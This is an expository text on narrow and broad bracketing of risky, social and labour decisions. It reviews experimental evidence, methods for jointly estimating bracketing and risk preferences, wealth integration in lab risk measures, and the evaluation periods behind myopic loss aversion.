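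The 6% is the least certain of these figures. With one error allowed, 25 people in the risk experiment passed only the partial-narrow test, yet just seven were classified as partial-narrow bracketers. Someone whose choices fit partial-narrow bracketing perfectly still counts as a narrow bracketer if their choices are within two errors of narrow bracketing. This adjustment for the partial-narrow model's flexibility is sensible, but the model is so flexible partly because Ellis and Freeman allowed any symmetric utility function. With a specific utility function, the model would allow fewer patterns and might end up accounting for more people.

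Because the payoff formula in the shopping experiment is known, each person's purchases can be used to estimate a range for the narrowness weight α. The best-fitting range included α = 1 for 64% of people and α = 0 for 24%. Nobody's choices fitted best with an α between 0.25 and 0.71, so an even compromise between separate and joint evaluation looks rare. But fruit comes in whole units, so the range that includes α = 1 extends down to 0.76, and the experiment can't distinguish a person who ignores the other store from one who gives the total a fifth of the weight.

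Pooling data from different people can hide these types. Ellis and Freeman found that average purchases in the shopping experiment fit neither narrow nor broad bracketing. An analyst who saw only the averages could conclude that people are partly narrow, although the classification counts just five of the 101 people as partly narrow.

Ignoring how people bracket can also hide what they want. In the second part of the first social decision, people split $16 into $6.80 and $9.20 on average, which suggests limited concern for equality. But the narrow bracketers gave $7.75 and $8.25, and the ten broad bracketers all gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other. In the first part, these ten gave the same two strangers $0 and $12, so each stranger received $14 in total. An observer who saw only the second part would wrongly conclude that the broad bracketers cared least about equality.

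### Checks on the result

Broad bracketing in these experiments requires extreme choices, such as putting all ten tokens on one asset, and some people may avoid extremes for other reasons. Ellis and Freeman therefore relaxed the no-waste test to accept choices within two tokens of the required extreme. In the risk experiment, this raised the number of people who passed from seven to ten. Random choices would pass the relaxed test 19% of the time, so few people seem to be broad bracketers who failed the original test because they dislike extremes. Ellis and Freeman also tried shopping experiments that relied less on extreme choices, but the results were too noisy to use. Nearly nine in ten people made mistakes in a one-store decision that didn't involve bracketing.

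Another possibility is that people choose narrowly in the first part they see and then adjust the second part to fit the first. The third shopping decision can be used to test this. Someone who bought five of each fruit at the first store would then buy two apples and nine oranges at the second. Only one of the 50 people who saw the stores in that order did so. In the reverse order, six of 51 people followed the corresponding pattern. Few people in these tasks, then, seem to take into account what they have already chosen, unlike the bettor at the races in the opening section.

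Practice may help a little. In the shopping experiment, 51 people came closer to the broad solution in the second two-store decision than in the first, while 36 moved further away.

### Required work and extra work

Fallucchi and Kaufmann tested both kinds of bracketing with labour instead of money gambles. Workers on Mechanical Turk decoded sequences of 12 letters into numbers, using a new key for each sequence so that the task stayed tedious. The experimenters then found each person's reservation wage, the lowest extra payment for which they would decode another 15 sequences. Three groups faced the choice in different forms:

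| Group | Already required | Less work | More work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Nothing | 15 sequences for a total of $6 | 30 sequences for a total of $2 + M |
| Narrow | 15 sequences, with a $2 fee | No extra sequences for an extra $4 | 15 extra sequences for an extra M |
| Low | No sequences, with a $2 fee | No extra sequences for an extra $4 | 15 extra sequences for an extra M |

The payment M varied from $4.25 to $8. The first two groups chose between the same totals, so broad bracketers should ask for the same wage in both. The last two groups saw the same offers but had different amounts of required work, so narrow bracketers should ask for the same wage in those.

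In one scenario, the average reservation wage was $2.88 in the broad group and $2.07 in the narrow group, a gap of 28%. Across the comparisons, the gap ranged from 13% to 28%, which clearly rejects broad bracketing. The low group asked for $2.31. The difference from the narrow group's $2.07 was significant only at the 10% level, so Fallucchi and Kaufmann don't reject narrow bracketing.

However, if people put some weight on their total workload, and extra work becomes more unpleasant as it adds up, the narrow group should have asked for a wage between those of the other two groups. It asked for less than either. Fitting the weighted mix to the averages gives an α of about 1.4, above the largest possible value of 1. This could easily be due to chance, or people in the low group may have wanted something extra for starting work at all, since they could collect $4 without doing any more work.

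A fourth group saw the total number of sequences but not the total pay, because the $2 fee was listed separately. Comparing this group with the broad group isolates the effect of adding the fee to both options. Fallucchi and Kaufmann found that this changed people's reservation wages, so they were not bracketing the money broadly either. An extra $2 barely changes anyone's wealth, so it shouldn't affect how much they mind doing 15 more sequences. People may have compared the payments proportionally, as Tversky and Kahneman's shoppers did with the calculator, since an extra dollar seems smaller next to $6 than next to $4.

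### Prompts, totals and effort

The experiments in London and on Mechanical Turk changed people's choices by doing the addition for them. Weaker interventions have had much less effect. Rabin and Weizsäcker's instructions already told people to examine both decisions before choosing, but 28% still picked the dominated pair.

Ellis and Freeman tested such a prompt by running the risk experiment online with 200 people. They told half of the participants to examine both parts before buying anything. They separately varied whether participants saw the two parts side by side or on different tabs. Neither change had a detectable effect on bracketing. They classified 168 participants as narrow bracketers and two as broad. With so few broad bracketers in any version, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

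The prompt did change where people looked. On the version with tabs, 28 of 102 people opened both tabs before making their final choices in both two-part decisions, and 22 of those 28 had received the prompt. But 21 of the 28 were still narrow bracketers, nearly the same proportion as among everyone else. In an online version of the shopping experiment, 16 people used the calculator to work out the pay for a basket that they could buy only by combining the stores. Nine of them then chose as narrow bracketers and three as broad bracketers. So people often bracket narrowly even when they have seen everything they need. But in the version with tabs, 33 people finished both decisions without having seen both parts in time to use them.

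Fallucchi and Kaufmann draw a stronger conclusion from their own results, that narrow bracketing is a mistake. They reason that their workers only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to another small sum, which takes too little effort to justify a worse decision. This is a convincing argument against the idea that people weigh the effort of each calculation and sensibly decide to skip it. It is less convincing against the idea that people follow a general habit of taking decisions one at a time, which might save effort across a whole day even though it leads to worse choices in this experiment.

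They also tried to make people think of the extra work as the tiring part. In a follow-up, they described the extra sequences as coming either before or after the 15 required ones. In one scenario the average reservation wage was $2.70 with no such description, $2.72 with "before" and $2.96 with "after". These differences were in the expected direction, but even the clearest were significant only at the 10% level.

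### Does a bracket belong to the person or to the task?

If each person always bracketed the same way, similar groups of people should contain similar shares of broad bracketers in every task. In Ellis and Freeman's experiments, the share was 2% for risk, 10% for dividing money and 27% for shopping. The gap between shopping and each of the other two is too large to be chance. The share of narrow bracketers varied less, from 67% to 78%, and those differences could be chance.

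Ellis and Freeman suggest that shopping may have felt more familiar, that having an objectively correct answer may have helped, or that risk may be especially hard to think about. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Part of the difference may also come from measurement, because almost everyone can be classified when the payoff formula is known, whereas 13% of people in the risk experiment could not be. Some of those people may have combined the parts but had preferences that the tests don't allow for.

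Results also differed between versions of the same task. In the online shopping experiment, only 5 of 46 people (11%) were broad bracketers, compared with 27% on paper. The online version used different participants and replaced the printed table of payoffs with a calculator, so either change could explain the difference.

The large effects of showing totals are weaker evidence on this question than they seem. A person who sees a list of combined gambles has only one decision to make, so narrow and broad bracketing require the same choice. The drop from 66% to 6% in the survey shows that presentation determines what people evaluate, but not that anyone changed from narrow to broad bracketing. The same drop would occur if everyone always evaluated each choice separately.

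Individuals showed some sign of bracketing consistently. In the shopping experiment, 20 people gave the exact broad answer in the first decision, 23 gave it in the third, and 12 gave it in both. If the answers were unrelated, about five people would have given it in both. Twenty people gave the exact narrow answer both times, when about 12 would be expected. Knowing how someone brackets one decision therefore helps to predict how they will bracket another of the same kind within the hour. Different people took part in the risk, social and shopping experiments, so we can't tell from these data whether someone who combines two stores would also combine two gambles.

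Personal background does little to predict who makes dominated choices. In their survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker found no significant effect of education on the rate of these choices. Non-white respondents chose dominated pairs less often, but based on their estimates, Rabin and Weizsäcker attribute this to greater risk tolerance, not to a difference in how respondents bracketed.

The choice of test also affects who can be classified. The arbitrage design in Fallucchi and Kaufmann's later paper, for example, can classify only people who value some bundle more in one choice than in another, and who they are may depend on whether the experimenter varies risk, workload or something else. The share of narrow bracketers found in one experiment is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for similar decisions by similar people, but a learner who applies it to a different task needs to check it against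 choices in that task.

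## Estimating the bracket and the risk preference together

A learner who doesn't know how someone brackets can estimate the bracket and the risk preference together from the same choices. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a family of utility functions with a few free parameters, such as the power function with curvature γ and loss aversion λ.
2. Write down the probability of each person's choices under narrow and under broad bracketing, using the two logit formulas from the opening section.
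3. Combine the two, either by supposing that each person is one type or the other, or by giving people a narrowness weight α.
4. Find the parameter values that together make the observed choices most probable. A Bayesian learner instead starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values, and updates it with the choices.

Step 3 matters because a mixture of types averages probabilities, while α averages values before the logit formula turns them into probabilities. For example, when the choice is between two plays of Samuelson's $200/$100 bet and none, with λ = 2.5 and φ = 0.1, a narrow bracketer refuses 99% of the time and a broad bracketer 8%. A population split equally between the two types therefore refuses 53% of the time, while one in which everyone has α = 0.5 refuses 78% of the time.

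People who all had α = 0.35 would also refuse 53% of the time, so a single refusal rate can't distinguish this uniform population from the mixed one. If everyone gets the offer twice, the populations differ in how often people refuse both times: 50% of the mixed population do, compared with 29% of the uniform one.

### A mixture of two types

Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a mixture to their survey, which contained 2,543 choices by 1,130 people. If m stands for all the choices that one person made, the likelihood is

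Pr(m) = q Pr(m | broad) + (1 − q) Pr(m | narrow),

where q is the share of broad bracketers. The mixing comes after the probabilities of a narrow bracketer's separate choices have been multiplied, so each person keeps the same type throughout. Both types have the same utility function and the same choice precision φ.

The bracket doesn't affect the choices of respondents who saw the combined totals, so those choices give information about utility and precision whatever q is. The choices between separate options then help determine q.

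For utility, Rabin and Weizsäcker used a flexible curve,

v(x) = [1 − exp(−r x^(1−γ))]/r for gains,

with a mirror image for losses that has its own r and γ. On each side of zero, the curve has constant relative risk aversion as r approaches zero and constant absolute risk aversion when γ is zero. With q and φ, that makes six parameters. The estimated q was 0.112, with a standard error of 0.049, so a rough 95% interval runs from 2% to 21%.

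They also fitted versions in which everyone is the same type. The log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the observed choices, so a value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Log likelihood | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | −1926.4 | 232.1 |
| Everyone narrow | −1928.7 | 229.8 |
| Everyone broad | −2128.8 | 29.7 |
| Random choice | −2158.5 | 0 |

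Narrow bracketing alone provides 99% of the mixture's improvement over random choice, and broad bracketing alone provides 13%. Adding broad bracketers to the narrow model gains only 2.3 points. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that this gain is statistically significant (p = 0.032), so the all-narrow model is slightly wrong, but for most purposes it approximates the mixture well.

None of these models predicts individual choices very well. The mixture gives the observed choices a geometric mean probability of about 47%, compared with 43% for random choice. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from differences between people, which the model can only treat as noise.

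The flexible curve has no loss-aversion coefficient, but its estimated parameters imply that a $500 loss weighs about 1.7 times as much as a $500 gain, and a $1,000 loss about 1.9 times as much as a $1,000 gain. To get a single coefficient, Rabin and Weizsäcker also fitted the simpler power function and found λ = 1.81 (standard error 0.14) and γ = 0.22. This familiar-looking λ comes from the curve that fits less well. The power function's log likelihood was −1951.5, 25 points worse than the flexible curve's, with two fewer parameters. The share of broad bracketers hardly changed, at 0.115, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on which of these two curves is used.

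### What a common preference costs

If a learner assumes that everyone has the same risk preference, it can combine thousands of choices when each person made only a few. But it can then mistake an unusual risk preference for a different bracket.

In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, for example, a narrow bracketer who likes gambling takes both gambles, B and D. A broad bracketer with the preferences that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 does the same. A mixture that gives everyone those preferences will tend to classify the gambler as broad. The estimated 11% could therefore include narrow bracketers with uncommon attitudes to risk and exclude some real broad bracketers.

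Rabin and Weizsäcker relaxed the assumption by giving each type its own γ and λ, though they still assumed that everyone within a type had the same preference. The log likelihood improved by only 0.2 points and q stayed at 11%. The estimate of λ was 1.77 for narrow bracketers and 2.75 for broad ones, but the second estimate has a standard error of 1.59 because so few people seem to be broad bracketers.

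A different calculation allows preferences to vary without limit and uses the two survey groups that saw the same 16 combinations presented differently. Broad bracketers would ignore the presentation, so they should choose each combination equally often in both groups. The share of respondents who bracket broadly and choose a given combination therefore can't exceed the smaller of its two observed frequencies. Adding up these smaller frequencies for the nine undominated combinations gives a ceiling of 33% on the share of broad bracketers. If all the broad bracketers had CARA preferences, each with their own r, the ceiling would be 17%.

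The 33% is an upper limit, and the true share could be far lower. But it shows how much the precision of the 11% estimate depends on assuming a common preference.

Differences in taste can also be mistaken for differences in bracketing when groups are compared. When Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted the mixture separately by gender, they estimated that 21% of men and no women were broad bracketers. The men were also especially willing to take risks over losses. The analysis gave each gender its own utility curve, but if men's tastes also varied more around their curve, some of the 21% may reflect differences in taste rather than broad bracketing.

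### One α for everyone, or one each

Bland, in *Application*, uses a continuous α instead and shows how much the answer depends on whether people share it. The data come from Ellis and Freeman's social experiment, in which 102 people divided money between two strangers. These are allocations between people, not gambles, so the preference that Bland estimates alongside α is a taste for equality. The utility function is

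u(x_A, x_B) = (x_A^β + x_B^β)^(1/β),

where x_A and x_B are the strangers' payments. At β = 1 only the total matters, and a lower β means a stronger preference for equal payments. Bland fitted four models:

| Model | What differs between people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative agent | Nothing | α = 0.21 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.27) |
| Individual | α, β and φ, with each person fitted alone | Most people's α is at least 0.5, and a few are near 0 |
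| Hierarchical | α, β and φ, drawn from a shared distribution | α clusters near 0.4 and 0.75 |
| Two types | Narrow or broad, plus β and φ | A probability that each person is narrow |

The first row suggests that people mostly bracket broadly, but the second suggests that most lean towards narrow bracketing. Bland gives the average of the individual estimates as 0.41, about twice the representative agent's α. That figure may be a mistake, because the published code computes it from a table that it has just filled with estimates of β. The contrast holds without it, since most of the individual estimates of α are well above the whole interval for the representative agent.

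The gap arises because a few extreme choices can have a large effect on a pooled estimate. In the third decision, people divided ten tokens worth $1 to either stranger, and another ten worth $1 to stranger A or $1.20 to stranger B. Someone who splits both sets evenly gives A $10 and B $11. A broad bracketer with a moderate taste for equality gives the first set to A and the second to B, so that they receive $10 and $12. With β = 0.5 and φ = 0.73, which are close to Bland's pooled estimates, the formula gives these odds:

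| α | Odds of two even splits against the all-or-nothing pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.21 | 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 million to 1 |

The best-fitting single α is low, even though Ellis and Freeman classified only ten of these 102 people as broad bracketers. If everyone had α = 1, the all-or-nothing choice would be almost impossible, so even a few people making it would rule that value out. If everyone had α = 0, the many even splits would be only mildly surprising. An α of 0.21 still favours the even splits by seven to one, so it doesn't mean that people usually chose as broad bracketers would.

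The same bias can occur with gambles. Suppose three quarters of the people offered two plays of Samuelson's bet are narrow bracketers and the rest are broad, so the average α is 0.75. With the λ and φ used earlier, they refuse 76% of the time. A learner who knows λ and φ but fits a single α to this rate will estimate 0.49, and data from more people won't correct the error.

### Two informative decisions per person

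Fitting each person separately removes the pooling bias but leaves very little data for each estimate. Only two of the five allocation decisions had two parts, so the other three help to estimate β and φ but provide no direct information about α. The intervals Bland plots are wide even though they contain only half of the posterior probability.

The third decision shows why. With β = 0.5, everyone whose α is between about 0.51 and 0.89 has the same best choice, which is to split the first set evenly and give four tokens of the second set to A and six to B. A fully narrow bracketer's best choice differs from this by one token. When β = 1, utility is linear, so α has no effect.

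The hierarchical model uses other people's choices to make up for some of the missing data. It assumes that a transformed version of α follows a bell curve across the population, and it pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the middle of that curve. This works less well if people form two groups, as the clusters near 0.4 and 0.75 suggest they do. Bland proposes a more flexible distribution but doesn't fit one.

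The two-type model assigns each person to a type, which is easier than estimating how narrowly each person brackets. It still lets β and φ vary across people, so a strong taste for equality is less likely to be mistaken for narrow bracketing than in a model that assumes everyone has the same preference.

### People who do neither

In all four of Bland's models, everyone brackets narrowly, broadly or somewhere in between. Ellis and Freeman did not impose this restriction and left some people unclassified.

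Suppose that, in a two-type model, such a person's five answers have a log likelihood of −33 if the person is broad and −30 if the person is narrow, at the group's usual precision. With equal shares of each type in the population, the model gives this person a 95% probability of being narrow. But the same answers would have a log likelihood of −18 if the person had picked tokens at random. Both types fit this person very badly, and the 95% means only that the narrow type fits less badly than the broad one.

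Bland's model can avoid this by giving the person a very low φ. Both types then predict nearly random choices, and the person's probability of being narrow moves towards the population share of narrow bracketers. The reported shares still add up to 100%, although this person's answers contributed almost nothing to them.

Bland points out that these misclassifications may not be random, so they can make either type look too common. Bland adds that a structural model could include a "something else" type, but only if the researcher specifies how that type behaves. Random choice is the easiest behavior to specify. It would account for careless people but not for those who follow another rule, such as basing their choices in the second part on what they did in the first.

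### Buying a hedge

More choices per person should help, and Zheng and Zhou designed an experiment with this in mind. At the Toulouse School of Economics in 2019, 176 people stated the most they would pay for each of four lotteries in three situations. For example, one lottery had a 50% chance of paying €10. In the investment task, participants faced no other risk. In one insurance task, they already held a gamble that would pay €10 exactly when the lottery paid nothing, so buying the lottery guaranteed €10, less its price. In the other insurance task, they stood to lose €10 exactly when the lottery paid €10, so buying it removed the risk of that loss.

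A narrow bracketer pays the same in all three tasks. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters and no probability weighting, Zheng and Zhou's model predicts the following maximum prices:

| α | As a gamble | As insurance over gains | As insurance over losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €2.85 | €5.45 | €4.55 |
| 0.5 | €2.85 | €3.82 | €3.83 |
| 1 | €2.85 | €2.85 | €2.85 |

The first column doesn't depend on α, so it gives information about loss aversion alone. The differences between the columns then help determine α.

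In the experiment, people generally paid more for a lottery when it served as insurance, so they can't all have been fully narrow bracketers. But those who were more cautious in the investment task also paid less for insurance, whereas cautious broad bracketers should have paid more for it. Partial-narrow bracketing explains both results.

Zheng and Zhou then estimated α for each person, restricting it to values between 0 and 1. They found α = 0 for 28.4% of people, α = 1 for 29.6% and a value in between for 42%. According to these estimates, narrow bracketing lowered the average price people would pay for the 50-50 lottery over €10 by 32.7% when it was insurance over gains and by 14.2% when it was insurance over losses.

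The 42% is hard to reconcile with Ellis and Freeman's classification of 6% of people as intermediate. Part of the difference comes from the methods, since Ellis and Freeman penalised the intermediate model for its flexibility, while Zheng and Zhou gave each person whichever α fitted best. Someone who combined the risks for some lotteries but not others could also end up with an α near the middle without weighing both evaluations in any single choice. Zheng and Zhou report that some people's partial bracketing remains statistically significant after correcting for the testing of 176 people, so the intermediate group is probably not all noise, though its size is much less certain.

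Zheng and Zhou count 228 choices per person, but participants only stated the price at which they would stop buying each lottery, and the software filled in the choices from that price. Each person therefore made 12 separate judgements, eight of them in the insurance tasks. Twelve judgements are still much better than two, but treating all 228 choices as independent would make the individual estimates look too precise.

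### Differences that the model leaves out

Zheng and Zhou warn that ignoring differences between people can exaggerate narrow bracketing, and they describe two ways in which this happens.

In the table of predicted prices, someone with α = 0.5 pays €3.82 for insurance over gains, which is 63% of the way down from the broad price to the narrow one. A researcher who allows only fully narrow and fully broad types will therefore tend to classify this person as narrow.

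The other arises when a single α is estimated for a whole group. Some participants paid so little for insurance that no α between 0 and 1 could explain it, given the preferences assigned to them. Their choices push the shared estimate up. But in Bland's analysis, the most influential choices came from broad bracketers and pushed the pooled estimate down. A learner therefore can't correct for pooling by always adjusting the estimate in the same direction.

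Group comparisons can change too. This table shows the α that Zheng and Zhou estimated for each group as a whole, next to the average of its members' individual estimates.

| Group | One α for the group | Average of individual α |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score on a reasoning test | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Higher score on a reasoning test | 0.592 | 0.493 |
| Lower numeracy | 0.583 | 0.520 |
| Higher numeracy | 0.477 | 0.479 |

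Better reasoners seem to bracket more narrowly in the group estimates but very slightly more broadly in the individual estimates. None of the differences between the group estimates was statistically significant, so the reversal mainly shows that neither pattern is reliable.

Noise causes a related problem. In their main model, Zheng and Zhou fixed φ at 1, because estimating it without allowing for enough differences in risk preferences pushed the curvature estimate towards zero. They later let φ, curvature and loss aversion vary more freely. The average α among women rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, but the estimate of λ for people who were more willing to take risks rose from 1.85 to 2.80. The average bracket was therefore easier to estimate than the risk preference in this experiment.

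### Checking an estimate

Before relying on an estimate, a learner can test the method with parameter recovery, which means choosing values of α, λ and φ, simulating choices in the actual experimental design, and checking whether the fitting procedure returns the chosen values. For an offer of two plays of Samuelson's bet, with λ = 2.5 and φ = 0.04 already known, the standard error of α is about 0.69 divided by the square root of the number of choices when the true α is 0.5. Two choices give a standard error of 0.49, which is too large to be useful for a parameter that must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 47 choices, and more if λ and φ are also unknown.

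Some simulations should violate the model's assumptions. Fitting a single α to a simulated mixture of types would have exposed the pooling bias described above. Simulating people who wrongly treat correlated gambles as independent would show whether the method misclassifies them as narrow bracketers.

When each person makes only a few choices, the prior can matter as much as the data. Suppose someone with the same known λ and φ refuses the two-play offer twice. Maximum likelihood gives α = 1, but the posterior mean is 0.66 under a uniform prior and 0.60 under a Beta(2, 2) prior, which favours middling values. This helps explain why none of Bland's individual estimates is close to fully narrow, while nearly 30% of Zheng and Zhou's participants are at exactly 1. Bland notes that the prior rules out estimates of exactly 0 or 1, whereas restricted maximum likelihood tends to put many people at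 those limits. Refitting the model with several priors shows which conclusions depend on the choice of prior.

Predicting choices that were not used to fit the model is a harder test, and Rabin and Weizsäcker report something close to it. Their best narrow model correctly predicted 63.3% of the survey choices, compared with 48.6% for the best broad model and 44.6% for random choice, but the narrow and broad models had both been fitted to those choices. Tversky and Kahneman's value function, with parameters estimated years earlier from other people, predicted 59.1%, much better than the broad model that had been fitted to the data.

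Testing the candidate models on random held-out rows of a price list shows little, because the neighbouring rows almost determine the answer. A better test holds out a whole kind of decision on which the models disagree. For example, the learner could fit the models to separate decisions and then predict what the same people choose when they see the totals. This would distinguish the three people in the earlier table, who refused two plays equally often but would respond differently to the totals.

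## Outside wealth, evaluation periods and payment rules

An analyst can estimate the bracket and the risk preference together only if they know what a person could have combined. This was easy to know in the experiments so far, because the experimenters wrote all the decisions and chose how to pay for them. Most data sets contain less information, and may leave out the money a person already has or how often an investor checks their returns. Under some payment rules, participants have nothing to combine.

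### Outside wealth in laboratory estimates

Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) introduced a standard laboratory measure of risk aversion. Participants make ten choices between a safe option, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Most people start with the safe option and then switch to the risky one, and a later switch indicates more risk aversion. Participants then repeat the list with every payoff multiplied by 20, 50 or 90.

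Holt and Laury calculated γ as though participants had no money outside the experiment. Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025) point out in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments* that some studies of insurance choices instead include people's income.

Heinemann (2005), in *Measuring Risk Aversion and the Wealth Effect*, shows that this assumption can determine whether people seem to become more or less risk averse as the stakes rise. The median participant switched when the chance of the higher amount reached 60% on the original list and 70% on a list with payoffs 20 times larger. The table gives the γ that these choices imply.

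| Assumed outside wealth | γ, original payoffs | γ, payoffs × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| $1,000 | about 100 to 300 | about 15 to 27 |

Holt and Laury concluded that relative risk aversion (γ) rises with the stakes, but if participants counted $1,000 of outside wealth, the same choices imply that it falls steeply. A single γ fits both lists only if the median participant counted no more than $7.50 of outside wealth. Heinemann repeated this analysis for the 160 participants who never switched back to the safe option. If they counted no outside wealth, γ must rise with the stakes for 62 of them and fall for 6. If they counted any realistic amount, it must rise for 12 and fall for 92.

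Two lists also make it possible to estimate how much outside wealth people take into account. A switching point on one list implies a different γ for each assumed level of wealth, so it gives a curve of possible pairs of wealth and γ. The other list gives a second curve, and the pair where the curves cross explains both choices. Heinemann warns that the stakes on the two lists must differ by a factor of at least ten. Otherwise the curves are nearly parallel, and a small error moves the crossing point a long way.

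Heinemann estimates that Holt and Laury's participants counted about 19 cents of outside money, using a more flexible utility function that he assumes all participants share. Data from a similar experiment by Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) give 44 cents. But someone who counts all their wealth could make the same choices if their relative risk aversion falls quickly enough as the total grows. Heinemann concedes that each person's choices on the two lists aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

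### Danish wealth records

For *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk* (2018), Andersen, Cox and colleagues matched each participant to government data on property, pensions, shares, bank deposits, cars and debts. In 2015, 442 adults in Greater Copenhagen each made 60 choices between lotteries, with prizes of up to 6,750 kroner (about $1,000). Their average net wealth was 3.07 million kroner (about $463,000). The data leave out cash, privately held companies and future earnings.

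In its simplest form, their model gives a prize y the utility

u(ωW + y),

where W is recorded wealth and ω is the share of it that the person counts. At ω = 1 the person adds all their wealth to the prize, and at ω = 0 they consider the prize alone. The weight ω differs from the narrowness weight α, because it changes how much money enters a single evaluation. Andersen and colleagues also let wealth and prizes be imperfect substitutes, but when ω is close to zero, the data can't show how well one replaces the other.

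The estimate of ω comes from comparing richer and poorer participants. If everyone counted all their wealth and had the same γ, someone with 3 million kroner would demand a premium for a small risk about a tenth as large as someone with 300,000 kroner would. In the data, net wealth on its own was almost unrelated to how cautiously people chose.

The estimated ω was 0.000006, with a standard error of 0.00002. At this estimate, a person with average wealth chose as if they owned 19 kroner. Andersen and colleagues note that this would buy half a breakfast meal at a Danish McDonald's. The log likelihood was −17,025 with ω free to vary, −17,028 with ω = 0 and −17,436 with ω = 1. Random choice would give about −18,382, so even full integration (ω = 1) fits the choices much better than chance, probably because many people prefer the lottery that pays more on average. When the researchers fitted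 the model to each person separately, 77% behaved as if they had less than 10 kroner, and nobody behaved as if they counted all their wealth.

Including outside wealth changes measured risk aversion in a way that γ alone doesn't show. Andersen and colleagues estimated γ = 0.64 with ω free. Gu and colleagues reran the analysis on a public version of the data, which has real choices but simulated wealth, and found γ = 0.65 with ω free. Fixing ω at 1 lowered γ to 0.39 and raised the estimated noise from 0.08 to 0.19.

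The two values of γ apply to very different sums. For an even chance of 100 or 5,000 kroner, Andersen and colleagues' own estimates give a certainty equivalent of 1,350 kroner, so the risk premium (the gap below the average payoff) is 1,200 kroner. With γ = 0.39 and all of an average person's wealth included, the premium is less than half a krone. In the full-integration model, participants are almost risk neutral and their cautious choices are explained as errors.

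Assuming more wealth made γ larger in the earlier single-bet calculation but smaller here, probably because everyone in the model shares one γ while their wealth varies widely. A γ of about 2,000 would make someone with average wealth suitably cautious about prizes of around 1,000 kroner. But someone with 100,000 kroner and the same γ would accept about 35 kroner instead of an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. No single γ fits both people, so the estimate ends up near risk neutrality and the noise term accounts for the rest.

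Andersen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing different people. If everyone counted all their wealth but richer people had a higher γ, the estimate of ω would be too low. To rule this out, researchers would need to observe the same people at different levels of wealth.

The researchers varied the sure amount on the screen for 220 participants, and the model fits the result poorly. With the estimates above, it predicts that the share refusing a gamble to win 180 or lose 160 kroner falls from nearly 80% when the sure amount is 300 kroner to about 40% when it is 2,700. Andersen and colleagues found no significant fall in caution over the range they tested, whereas the students in the earlier experiment by Harrison and colleagues became bolder as the sure amount rose. Both groups therefore seem to ignore outside wealth, but their utility over the money on the screen seems to differ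 in shape.

Gu and colleagues also tested the Danish result with three Dutch experiments, using self-reported wealth and income. In all three, people counted less than 10 cents of every €1,000 of wealth. They counted up to €7 of every €1,000 of monthly income. At the average personal income in the experiment with that highest figure, this is about €10, which is tiny compared with the income but not with prizes that started at €5.

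One group in the same experiment faced hypothetical prizes of €750 to €9,750, and its estimated weight on personal income was 0.295. This could mean that larger stakes make people think about their finances. However, the weights on household income and on both measures of wealth were 0.002 or less, so the evidence is weak. Heinemann argues that the weight must be positive for very large decisions, since people try to diversify their investments. An ω estimated from small lotteries may therefore predict someone's choice of pension poorly.

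### Inferring how often investors evaluate

Investment data also leave out the evaluation period, which is the length of time over which an investor adds up returns before judging the result. This period can be much shorter than the investor's planning horizon. Someone saving for retirement in 30 years may experience every quarterly statement as a gain or a loss. Benartzi and Thaler call the combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion."

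Benartzi and Thaler inferred the evaluation period by fixing λ at 2.25 and the other parameters of prospect theory at Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. For periods of 1 to 18 months, they drew 10,000 returns from US data for 1926–1990 and calculated how attractive stocks, bonds and Treasury bills would be to someone who evaluated them that often. Stocks became more attractive as the period grew, and matched the safer assets at 9 to 12 months, depending on the comparison. Benartzi and Thaler settled on roughly a year.

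The inferred evaluation period depends on the loss aversion coefficient, λ. When Benartzi and Thaler dropped probability weighting and made utility linear apart from loss aversion, λ = 2.25 implied a period of 8 months. A period of 12 months required λ = 2.77.

A simplified calculation shows the extent of this trade-off. Suppose that stocks return an average of 6.5% a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%, and that returns are normally distributed and independent over time. The investor measures gains and losses against the safe asset and has linear utility apart from loss aversion. They are indifferent between stocks and the safe asset when λ equals the average gain divided by the average loss. Both averages include every period, with a gain of zero in periods without a gain and a loss of zero in periods without a loss.

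| Evaluation period | λ at which the investor is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.27 |
| 3 months | 1.50 |
| 1 year | 2.26 |
| 2 years | 3.18 |
| 5 years | 6.32 |

An analyst who sees only that an investor is indifferent between the two assets can't tell which row describes them. With the λ of 1.81 that Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from their survey, the period would be just over six months. (These figures differ from Benartzi and Thaler's partly because they measured gains and losses from zero.)

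The trade-off also affects predictions. With λ fixed, the premium that makes this investor indifferent falls with the square root of the evaluation period. Benartzi and Thaler's simulations give almost the same pattern:

| Evaluation period | Required premium in their simulations | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 years | 4.65% | 4.6% |
| 5 years | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 2.1% |
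| 20 years | 1.4% | 1.5% |

A learner who attributes an investor's caution entirely to λ will therefore miss how much more risk the investor might accept if they checked their returns less often.

Benartzi and Thaler give two reasons to think that investors evaluate their portfolios about once a year. People file taxes and receive their most detailed investment reports annually, and an investor who evaluates once a year would put about half of their money in stocks, as many people with university retirement plans do. These reasons make a one-year period plausible, but they don't measure when investors actually evaluated their portfolios. A six-month period with a somewhat lower λ would also be plausible.

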